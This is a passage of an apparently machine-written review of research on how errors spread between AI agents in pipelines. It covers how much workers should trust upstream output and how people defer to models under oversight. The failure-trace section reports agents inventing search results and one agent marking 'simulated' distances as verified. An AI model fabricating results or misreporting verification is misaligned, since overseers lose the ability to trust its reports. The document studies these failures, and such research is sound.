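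In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an actual handover between two agents. The first agent drafted an answer, and the second received the draft along with its own evidence, such as the passages needed for a multi-hop question or the structure of a database it had to query. The researchers tested five models as the receiver, from the old GPT-4o-mini to newer models such as GLM-5, on five sets of questions. They first checked which questions each receiver could answer without the draft in at least two of three attempts.

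Of the 2,667 such cases, the receivers got 297 (11.1 percent) wrong with the draft, and the rate reached 32 percent for one combination of receiver and test. These figures include cases where the draft was right, so the rate for wrong drafts alone must be higher. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the lost answers, and in 77 of them the receiver had given exactly the same wrong answer as the sender, despite having the evidence and the ability to do better.

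The drafts also helped when the sender was right. Withholding them in those cases lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points, so a receiver can't just ignore what it is sent.

Gong and colleagues also tested other explanations for the changed answers. A second look at the question did little harm by itself. GPT-4o-mini lost 2 right answers when it reconsidered the database questions without a draft, compared with 17 when it saw the draft. Deference to a teammate did not seem to explain the changes either. On the largest set of multi-hop questions, calling the draft "unverified tool output" or naming no source made no measurable difference. This agrees with Satla and Nagaraj's finding that a label naming the author has little effect on whether a model corrects an error. Neither letting the receiver commit to an answer before it saw the draft nor telling it to prioritize the evidence protected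 it from wrong drafts.

Accuracy depended on the draft's conclusion. The researchers reversed it while keeping the citations and the step-by-step format. In all 11 combinations they tested, accuracy fell when they made a right conclusion wrong and rose when they made a wrong one right. Changing only the answer line and one other sentence had a significant effect in four of nine combinations. The answer line therefore has some influence of its own, as in Garcia's experiments, but the supporting reasoning adds to it.

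Telling the receiver where the error was helped most. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place did not help. Anyone who can point to the right place has already found the error, so this is mainly evidence that receivers could repair errors they had failed to notice. Fewer answers were lost with better senders because they made fewer mistakes, but receivers still accepted some of those mistakes.

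### Chains in which later agents cannot see the problem

Gong's receivers had evidence of their own, but in many chains each agent sees only what the previous one wrote, like the parent that learns only that the crates hold 460 bottles. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this restriction in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. The four stages of their chain extract the facts from a problem, set up the calculation, carry it out and format the answer. They planted one error in the first stage's output, made up of a false intermediate step and a wrong answer line, and showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages.

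The table shows accuracy on 120 problems from a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. "Hidden" means that the later stages could not see the problem, and "visible" means that all three stages could.

| Model | No error, hidden | Error, hidden | Error, visible | No error, visible | One direct call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 60.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 80.8% | 81.7% |
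| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 58.3% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 36.7% | 38.3% | 51.7% |

Accuracy after the error roughly tripled when the stages could see the problem. Most of the benefit came from showing it to the first stage after the error. For Qwen3-14B, showing it to that stage alone raised accuracy from 20.8 to 53.3 percent and used about 60 extra tokens per problem.

Bu and colleagues also replaced the words of the problem with blanks, which kept the prompt about as long, and the benefit largely disappeared. In another test, they showed the problem to all the later stages but replaced the faulty message with a line that contained no information. Phi-4 scored 21 points higher with this line than with the faulty message, and Llama scored 12.5 points higher. The Qwen models did about equally well with either. So the later stages probably recovered by solving the problem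 again, and the faulty message was at best no help.

The chain has little purpose if the later stages redo the work, and the last column supports this. Even with no planted error, the chain in which each stage saw only the previous output did worse than a single direct call for three of the four models. For Phi-4, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A shorter, three-stage chain did about as well as a single call.

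Like the stages, an added inspector was limited when it could not see the problem. Accuracy was 36 to 61 points lower than with an inspector that could. With the two Qwen models, the inspector that could not see the problem changed no answers. All of these models are small and ran with reasoning switched off. The problems are also short enough to copy into every prompt, unlike the dozens of files that a subagent may have read.

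### From a wrong figure to an approved report

Agents usually rewrite what they receive, and an error may become harder to recognise each time. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied this in a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher copies figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text.

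In one of their examples, about the aircraft maker Boeing, the researcher gives the cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. From this the analyst calculates an increase of 8.3 percent on the previous year. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, who has no filings to compare with the report, approves it as well structured and soundly reasoned. At the start, someone could have found the error by looking up one number. Checking the 8.3 percent requires the figures for two years and a division, and the supply chain explanation gives readers no reason to check.

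Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher agent's output for 140 questions. Most were off by 15 to 40 percent. They then checked each agent's text for the errors, using both an AI judge and a program. The judge, GPT-4o, was told to flag anything suspicious but had no source documents. The program compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

| Text written by | AI judge | Number comparison | Either |
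|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that rewriting hides errors. It probably does, but some of the drop may have occurred because rewriting removed errors. The rates are shares of all 346 planted figures, and a report of 300 to 500 words leaves some figures out, so the table doesn't separate disguised errors from removed ones. In a later experiment, with a different model and no checks, only 65.9 percent of the planted figures were still in the text after the writer's step and 60.7 percent after the reviewer's. If the first experiment lost figures at a similar rate, the judge may have found most of those that remained. An omitted figure can still do damage through a ratio calculated from it.

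The judge's detection rates are also hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. Singh and Pawar tested four other models on the researcher's text, and all four noticed wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts. This is presumably because a change of several percentage points often looks absurd, while a wrong dollar amount, such as $71.2 billion for Boeing's costs, can look plausible. The best of the four, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 98 percent of the wrong percentages and 86 percent of the wrong dollar amounts.

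The later experiment compared a check after each handover with a single check at the end. Both used a program that checked figures against the right values.

| Checks | Planted figures in the final report | Reports with no planted figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| At the end only | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| After each handover | 16.2% | 68.6% |

Singh and Pawar take this as proof that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the checks between agents passed the right value to the next agent, while the final check could only record errors because no agent came after it. It could not lower the number of surviving figures, so the 2.3-point difference from having no check must come from ordinary variation between runs. A fair comparison would let the final check send the report back for repair. The experiment does show that early correction works when the checker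 already has the right figures.

The separate checks caught 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 percent of the errors. Singh and Pawar treat the decline as a measure of how rewriting makes errors harder to catch, and multiply the shares that escaped each check:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106.

This would mean that 10.6 percent of the errors escape all three checks. In fact 23.1 percent did. The first check caught 75.4 percent, and all three together caught only 76.9 percent. The second check mostly caught errors that the first had already reported and the analyst had not removed. By the third check, only about a quarter of the planted figures were still in the text, and many of these were hard for the program to match, for instance because the text gave them in different units. So the later checks look worse largely because of which errors remained after the first. Measuring how much rewriting itself reduces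 detection would require a chain with no earlier checks.

Agents did not always correct the errors that checks caught. In 87 of the 266 cases (33 percent) where a check caught a planted figure, the next agent dropped the figure but did not put in the correct one, which left a gap in the report.

Scoring by comparing numbers can also count a warning as an error, because an analyst who writes that "$71.2 billion looks wrong" has still repeated the planted figure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes this problem in a team of three trip-planning agents. In one example, an agent's instructions contained weather for the wrong month. The AI judge that scored the team counted agents' reports of a teammate's error as their own errors, which penalises the honest reporting that a chain needs most.

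### How much of an error each agent passes on

If each agent passes on a predictable share of the errors it receives, testing the agents one at a time should make it possible to predict what the whole system will do. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, called REPA, in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They run a system twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error. A language model then scores how much each agent's input changed between the two runs, and how much its output changed, from 0 (no difference) to 1. From many such pairs of runs, REPA estimates how strongly errors elsewhere affect each agent's input and how strongly a change in that input affects the agent's output.

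Consider a child that counts the bottles in the crates from an inventory list, and a parent that adds the loose bottles. Someone plants an error of size *z* in the child's copy of the list. If the child's output changes by 0.8 for each unit of change in its input, the change in its output is 0.8*z*. If 0.9 of that change reaches the parent's input and the parent passes on half, the change in the final answer is

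0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × *z* = 0.36*z*.

This parent reduces the error. If it also reads the faulty list directly, that second path adds 0.5*z*, for a total of 0.86*z*. REPA adds up all such paths through a system. The real version keeps separate scores for four types of error, such as factual errors and irrelevant content, so each number becomes a small table that also records how one type turns into another.

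The example shows why an error in a shared source is much more harmful than one at a single agent. Yu and colleagues tested six arrangements of agents, including chains, debates and hierarchies, on multi-hop questions. A factual error that every agent could see lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points for the same kind of error at one agent.

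REPA was good at predicting which conditions would do the most damage. Across three Qwen models, the correlation between the predicted and measured order was 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler method, which related the planted error directly to the final change and left out the agents in between, reached 0.36 to 0.58. REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26.

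The method can also help to locate a faulty agent. An agent whose output has deteriorated may only have inherited the problem, so REPA subtracts the part of the decline that upstream agents account for. When the researchers disabled one agent, REPA identified it 77 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for choosing the agent whose output had changed most. But a disabled agent returned only a notice that its answer was unavailable, which is far easier to trace than a plausible wrong answer such as 460.

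A small REPA value does not show that an agent noticed anything, because the answer also stays the same when a parent recomputes the 460 without saying so or never needed it. The reference run can also be wrong, so a changed answer is not always worse. Some of the scores may be biased, because the model that scored these predictions was also given a description of the planted error, though it was told not to use it as evidence.

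REPA does not allow negative values, so a larger error at the start can never lead it to predict a smaller one at the end. Other models of how risk spreads make a similar assumption. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, drop it and allow a receiver to pass on an error, correct one or spoil a right answer. Their method reads the messages between two agents and estimates the receiver's risk of being wrong as

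risk score = *b* + (1 − *r*) × *d*₀ + *r* × *d*₁.

Here *b* is the receiver's risk judged from its own output, *r* is the estimated chance that the sender is wrong, and *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the effects of the exchange if the sender is right or wrong. A negative *d*₁ means that the receiver seems to have rejected a bad message. (A standard function then turns the score into a probability.)

In 46 of 54 comparisons on arithmetic and medical questions, this method distinguished wrong final answers from right ones better than a method that read only the receiver's text. So the way a receiver responds to a message contains some information about whether it handled the message well. But the method works only after the receiver has answered, and with the smallest model it was often close to chance on the medical questions. All the agents were Qwen3 models with at most 4 billion parameters.

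### How real runs failed

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied errors that agents made on their own rather than errors planted by researchers. They traced the errors in 95 failed runs by real systems of agents, taken from two public collections. Most tasks were questions that required web searches or files. For each run, an AI annotator (Claude) read the whole record and identified the earliest mistake that led to the failure.

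That mistake typically came early, at a median of 18 percent of the way through the run. In the larger collection, the visible failure came a median of 5.5 steps after the mistake, and at most 126 steps after. The most common mistake, at 42 percent, was making a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 26 percent, an agent had made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran. Invented facts took a median of 5 steps to cause a visible failure, and misread observations took 8.5.

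Manager agents also passed errors to their teams. In ten runs, mostly at the very start, a manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. The agents never saw the real question, so they could have done everything right and still failed.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), the record contained evidence that contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. Most of these failures were therefore not mainly due to a lack of information, unlike failures in chains where later stages could not see the problem.

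A problem was flagged in 29 runs, most often by the agent that had made the mistake or the one in charge. The agents usually responded by trying again or making a new plan. No response fully removed the mistake, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the agents soon ran into the same trouble. Errors in a plan had a similar effect in the tool-using workflows that distractors disrupted.

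These figures come from collections that contain only failed runs. If an agent had noticed a mistake and removed it completely, the run would probably have succeeded and would not be in the sample. This selection nearly guarantees the finding that no response worked, so the finding does not show that agents rarely recover. The 72 percent also does not show how often agents ignore contradicting evidence in general.

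People also did not check the annotations directly, though Wang and colleagues compared them with existing human labels for 88 runs. Those labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which may not be the first mistake. The annotation and the label were within one step of each other in 59 percent of the runs. Where they differed, the annotator usually chose an earlier step, often because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that an agent later acted on.

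Without relying on an annotator's judgment, a text search of the larger collection found that 26 of the 58 runs by one system, Magentic-One, crashed when a content filter blocked a request to the model. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the one in charge for 21 of those 25 failures, most often the agent that browsed the web.

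## How much a worker should trust what it is given

A parent could avoid accepting wrong subanswers by doubting all of them, but it would waste effort and spoil some that were right. The system's designer therefore has to decide how much each worker should doubt what it receives, which depends largely on how often that work is wrong.

### When doubt raises accuracy

Suppose a parent tries to repair every subanswer it doubts. Five quantities determine whether this helps:

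- *e*, the share of incoming subanswers that are wrong;
- *d*, the detection rate;
- *g*, the chance that the parent puts a detected error right;
- *f*, the false alarm rate;
- *h*, the chance that the parent ruins a right subanswer after a false alarm.

Doubt repairs a share *e* · *d* · *g* of all subanswers and ruins a share (1 − *e*) · *f* · *h*. Miscorrections leave accuracy unchanged, so they drop out of the sum. Doubt therefore raises accuracy when

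*e* · *d* · *g* > (1 − *e*) · *f* · *h*,

or, solved for *e*, when

*e* > *fh* / (*fh* + *dg*).

With the invented values *d* = 0.7, *g* = 0.4, *f* = 0.05 and *h* = 0.3, the break-even point is 0.015 / 0.295, or about 5 percent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 subanswers.

| Share wrong | Wrong subanswers repaired | Right subanswers ruined | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.6 | 14.7 | −9.1 |
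| 5% | 14.0 | 14.3 | −0.3 |
| 10% | 28.0 | 13.5 | +14.5 |
| 20% | 56.0 | 12.0 | +44.0 |

This parent notices most errors and rarely raises a false alarm, but it does harm if its child is right 98 percent of the time.

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) derives the same condition from two rates: the share of wrong answers that a step corrects (*dg*) and the share of right answers that it corrupts (*fh*). If 75 percent of the incoming answers are right, the correction rate must be more than 3 times the corruption rate for the step to raise accuracy. If 95 percent are right, it must be more than 19 times the corruption rate. In that case, a step that corrupts more than 1 in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

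In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) measured both rates for models that revised their own answers without new information. The tests included GSM8K and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. The break-even points below are calculated from Zhang's counts.

| Model and test | Wrong at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Break-even share wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
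|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 83% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 35% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 20% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 8% | +6.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 14% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 6% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 11% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 13% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it had few wrong answers to correct. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. These rates might be better when a parent revises a child's work, since models correct more errors in someone else's message than in their own.

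Urging models to be critical lowered their accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions to reconsider their BoolQ answers, and average accuracy fell with all five, though least with a neutral one. As the encouragement to switch grew stronger, the number of right answers the models changed to wrong ones rose more than the number of wrong answers they corrected.

Zhang also trained classifiers to predict from the first answer whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8 percent with no revisions, 72.3 percent with every answer revised, and 86.0 percent with revisions only when the classifier predicted they would help. But for a Qwen3 coding model on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 percent, while using the classifier left it at 56.1. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because the records don't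 establish that the classifiers' test data were fully separate.

### What a check costs

The formula so far treats checking as free. If a right subanswer is worth 1 and each check costs *k*, doubt pays when

*e* > (*fh* + *k*) / (*fh* + *dg*).

With the same invented values and a penalty of 0.01 for each check, the break-even point rises from 5.1 to 8.5 percent. Ruining a correct subanswer may also do more harm than repairing a wrong one does good, for instance if somebody has already acted on the correct figure. If a ruined subanswer counts twice as much as a repaired one, the break-even point is 9.7 percent even with no penalty for checking.

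*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that if a worker can decline to act, a check becomes more valuable as mistakes become more serious, but only up to a point. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a premise has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and a check is right 90 percent of the time. A premise that passes the check still has about a 1.2 percent chance of being wrong. If acting on a false premise is more than 82 times as harmful as not acting, the worker should decline even after the premise passes, so the check is useless. If it is less than twice as harmful, the worker should act even after the premise fails. An imperfect check is useful only between these limits, and a more accurate one is useful over a wider range.

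People may also skip checks that their employer would want. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses how much to delegate to an AI system and how carefully to check its output. Extra effort catches fewer and fewer additional errors and becomes more and more burdensome. The benefit of delegating is proportional to the amount delegated, so the worker does best to delegate everything or nothing, and a slight difference in checking ability can change which is better. Workers who are bad at finding errors may rationally delegate with little or no checking, which can leave their employer worse off than without AI. The model leaves out one of the main reasons to trust what one is given, which is that checking can lower accuracy when a worker mistakes correct output for an error.

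### Flagging without revising

The parent can instead flag a doubtful subanswer and leave it unchanged. A false alarm then wastes somebody's time but doesn't make a correct subanswer wrong.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that flags go to someone with the original records, who repairs 90 percent of the flagged errors and leaves right subanswers alone. Handling each flag takes time worth 5 percent of a right subanswer. If 2 percent of 1,000 subanswers are wrong, the parent flags 14 wrong ones and 49 right ones. The recipient repairs 12.6 errors and uses time worth 3.2 right subanswers, for a net gain of about 9.5. If the parent had revised the flagged subanswers itself, the net loss would have been 9.1. The break-even error rate falls from about 5 percent to 0.4 percent, not counting the parent's own checking.

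The result depends heavily on how the recipient handles flags. If handling a flag takes away 20 percent of the value of a right subanswer instead of 5 percent, the gain disappears at this error rate. More than three quarters of the flags are false alarms, so the recipient may start to ignore them.

Flagging is most useful for a worker that can notice more errors than it can fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a 2026 paper on older models, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5 percent of errors but corrected only 26.8 percent. A Claude model in the same test detected 10.1 percent and corrected 29.1 percent, so it must have fixed many errors it had not reported. Allowing that model only to flag errors would have lost most of its corrections.

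### The case for trust

Delegation saves no effort if the parent redoes the work, as the later stages seem to have done in the chain that Bu and colleagues tested. People rely on a similar division of labour to know things. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher John Hardwig's argument that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on what others report. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds that close monitoring can make AI more expensive than a human worker for high-stakes tasks.

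Needless doubt also damages good work. When Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own short programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28 of them, or 7.8 percent. At that rate, revising a set of programs that was 95 percent correct would leave fewer working programs, even if the model repaired every broken one. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) finds that some methods make models correct themselves often without making them more accurate, and concludes that a model also has to leave its work alone when no correction is needed.

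A worker that keeps checking may never act. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tested this with a game in which four agents each know one part of a password. An agent can pay a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it too, or it can submit a password. The right password frees the survivors, and a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If no agent submits a password, the game eliminates one at random. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script.

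When the scripted agent was always right, four of the six models made roughly 60 to 85 percent fewer checks than they did without memory of earlier games. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed its behaviour. In the versions where the scripted agent sometimes failed, Flash made 5.6 checks per game and survived 44 percent of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.9 and survived 84 percent. Almost all of Flash's deaths happened because nobody had submitted a password.

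The rules of this game penalize delay, though, and Flash may have done badly for reasons other than its checking. The most trusting models did not always do best either. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the highest score with a reliable partner, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtook it when the partner failed in the first game and again later.

### The case for doubt

An error is easiest to catch where its evidence is still visible. The child that counts the crates can see the 40 and the 12, but the parent may see only the 460, and the person who orders the labels sees only the 520. Boeing's wrong cost figure likewise became harder to check as more agents built on it. Trusting a subanswer until the final report therefore makes its errors harder to catch.

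Checks also matter more in longer chains. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives a formula for a step that succeeds with probability *r* and a check that removes a share *v* of its errors:

new success rate = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *v*).

If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and each check removes 60 percent of the errors, the success rate of one step rises only to 98 percent, but that of a ten-step chain rises from 60 to 82 percent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) argues that how finely error correction is applied is critical in tasks with thousands or millions of dependent steps. Choosing among complete solutions by majority vote, as some coding systems do, may come too late.

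The chain formula also leaves out false alarms, which make a large difference. Frequent checks help a long chain only if each check does more good than harm. With the invented values from the first example, a step that is right 95 percent of the time is almost exactly at the break-even point, so checking every step would leave the ten-step chain's accuracy at about 60 percent.

Trust also hurts results when the incoming work is worse than what the worker could do alone. Llama 3.2 solved 83.8 percent of Reitich's 500 arithmetic problems by itself, but only 67.4 percent after it read solutions by a Mistral model. The Mistral model solved 34.6 percent by itself and 85.2 percent after it read Llama's solutions. It therefore matters whether a worker can tell which colleagues are reliable.

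### Learning whom to trust

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tried to teach models to judge other models by their record. In the main experiments, a model had to answer a question after seeing four peers' answers to it and a record of their answers to five earlier questions. In preliminary tests, small models trained on both at once had mostly ignored the record and judged the peers by how convincing their current answers looked.

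Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task into two stages:

1. The model sees only the record. It describes how reliable each peer has been and names the most trustworthy one.
2. The model sees its own description, the new question and the peers' answers, and then gives its answer.

Zhou and colleagues trained only two small Qwen3 models, with one reward for naming the right peer and another for a correct final answer. Larger models followed the two stages without this training.

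In the harder version of the test, one peer was always right and the other three argued for wrong answers. The researchers then made the peer with the good record wrong on the final question and one with a bad record right. In another test, all four peers were wrong. The table shows accuracy on science questions from GPQA when the peers gave answers without reasoning.

| Condition | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5-mini |
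|---|---|---|---|
| No peers | 90.0% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Peers, no record | 87.5% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Peers with a record, two stages | 97.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| Two stages, record reversed | 35.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Two stages, all peers wrong | 35.0% | 45.0% | 72.5% |
| Two stages, all peers wrong, own solution added | 55.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% |

Each score comes from only 40 questions, so one question is worth 2.5 points, but the drop for Gemini 3 Flash is far too large to be chance. It scored 90 percent alone and fell to 35 percent because it followed a peer with a good track record. When all the peers were wrong, it did better without a track record (72.5 percent) than with one. Zhou and colleagues take the fall after the reversal as proof that the method works, since it shows that models use the record. They also warn that a peer with a good record may later fail or come under someone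 else's control.

In the last row, the model also solves the question independently and considers its own solution alongside the peers' answers. This recovers some of the lost accuracy, but the model has to redo the work it was supposed to take from others.

With the peers' reasoning visible, training did not improve Qwen3-4B's score on general-knowledge questions. It scored 90.0 percent both with the two stages and without any training, compared with 78.9 percent without the record. On the science questions, training raised its score from 57.5 to 70.0 percent.

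The record listed the peers' earlier answers but not the right ones, so a model had to work out which peer had been right. The two trained models named the right peer for at least 82 percent of the general-knowledge questions, but for no more than 53 percent of the science ones. Qwen3-8B answered 12 of 16 science questions correctly when it had named the right peer, and 8 of 24 when it had not. A model that cannot judge the current answer may also be unable to judge the earlier ones, unless someone marks in the record which were right.

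### People who defer when they do not know

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reported in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. This looked like evidence that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. The researchers suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer for the rest.

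That rule can produce an impressive result without any supervision. In an invented example, a person knows the answers to half of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right 70 percent of the time on both halves. The person alone scores 62.5 percent, the model 70 percent and the pair 85 percent. But the person catches the model's errors only on questions they could have answered without it. If the questions were so hard that the person knew only 2 percent of the answers, the pair would miss 98 percent of the model's errors.

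The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because people would also send more messages about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern in the other half of the original study, which used questions about long stories. Participants had five minutes and could not read a whole story. They could rarely have known an answer beforehand, so the rule cannot explain the benefit in that half.

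Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 percent of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Those with suggestions scored 73 percent and those without scored 74 percent, so on average participants would have done at least as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

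Researching GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it, which is weak evidence when a person doesn't know where to look for a contradiction. Experts judged that only 39 percent of GPT-4's suggestions on the questions it got wrong would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

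### What a worker needs in order to doubt well

More effort did not help these participants much, because they had no way to tell right answers from wrong ones. In terms of the formula, a worker needs something that raises *d* more than it raises *f*.

Access to sources can help a worker decide how much to trust an answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether or not the answers were right. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. Lumbroso proposes that workers state what would have changed each important choice, in a form that others can test, and list what they did not verify. If a worker reports "460 bottles, from 40 crates of 12; a different crate size would change this", the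 recipient can redo the sum, which gives 480, and look up the crate size. The supporting cases come mostly from Lumbroso's own projects. A worker can also invent a source, but checking it may expose the invention.

The parent can estimate *e* from the child's record of past reliability, but the record has to be long to be useful. A child that is wrong 10 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of getting five answers in a row right, and its chance of a perfect record doesn't fall below 5 percent until 29 answers. Five answers were enough for Zhou and colleagues' models because in the harder test each peer was either always right or always wrong. The record should also cover similar tasks, since a child that counts well may be bad at reading dates.

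Models may also misjudge a partner's record. In Chen's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57 percent of its checks at a partner that had failed in the first two games, but only 24 percent at one that had failed in the first and fifth. After a single failure, GPT-5.1 mostly checked the partner responsible, while the two Claude models checked the whole team. Checking everyone makes sense if the failure had a shared cause, such as a faulty document that the whole team used, but otherwise it wastes effort on partners that did nothing wrong.

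Finally, a worker needs a way to report doubt without having to solve the problem. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) includes a critic prompt that provides one. It tells the model not to assume the answer is right or wrong, to flag an error only if it can identify a specific one, and not to produce a new answer. Requiring a specific error should reduce false alarms, but it would also keep a parent from reporting that 460 seems odd when it can't say why. A system could accept both specific errors and unexplained doubts, and label them differently.

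Workers also have to be willing to use this option. Tomašev and colleagues describe how junior staff in aviation and medicine may keep quiet when a superior seems to be wrong, and suggest that AI agents may be similarly reluctant to challenge a request. They recommend that agents be able to question an ambiguous request or ask a person to verify it. Such questions are most useful when they go to whoever still has the evidence. The parent that doubts the 460 should ask the child for the number of crates and the crate size, because the person who orders the labels knows even less.
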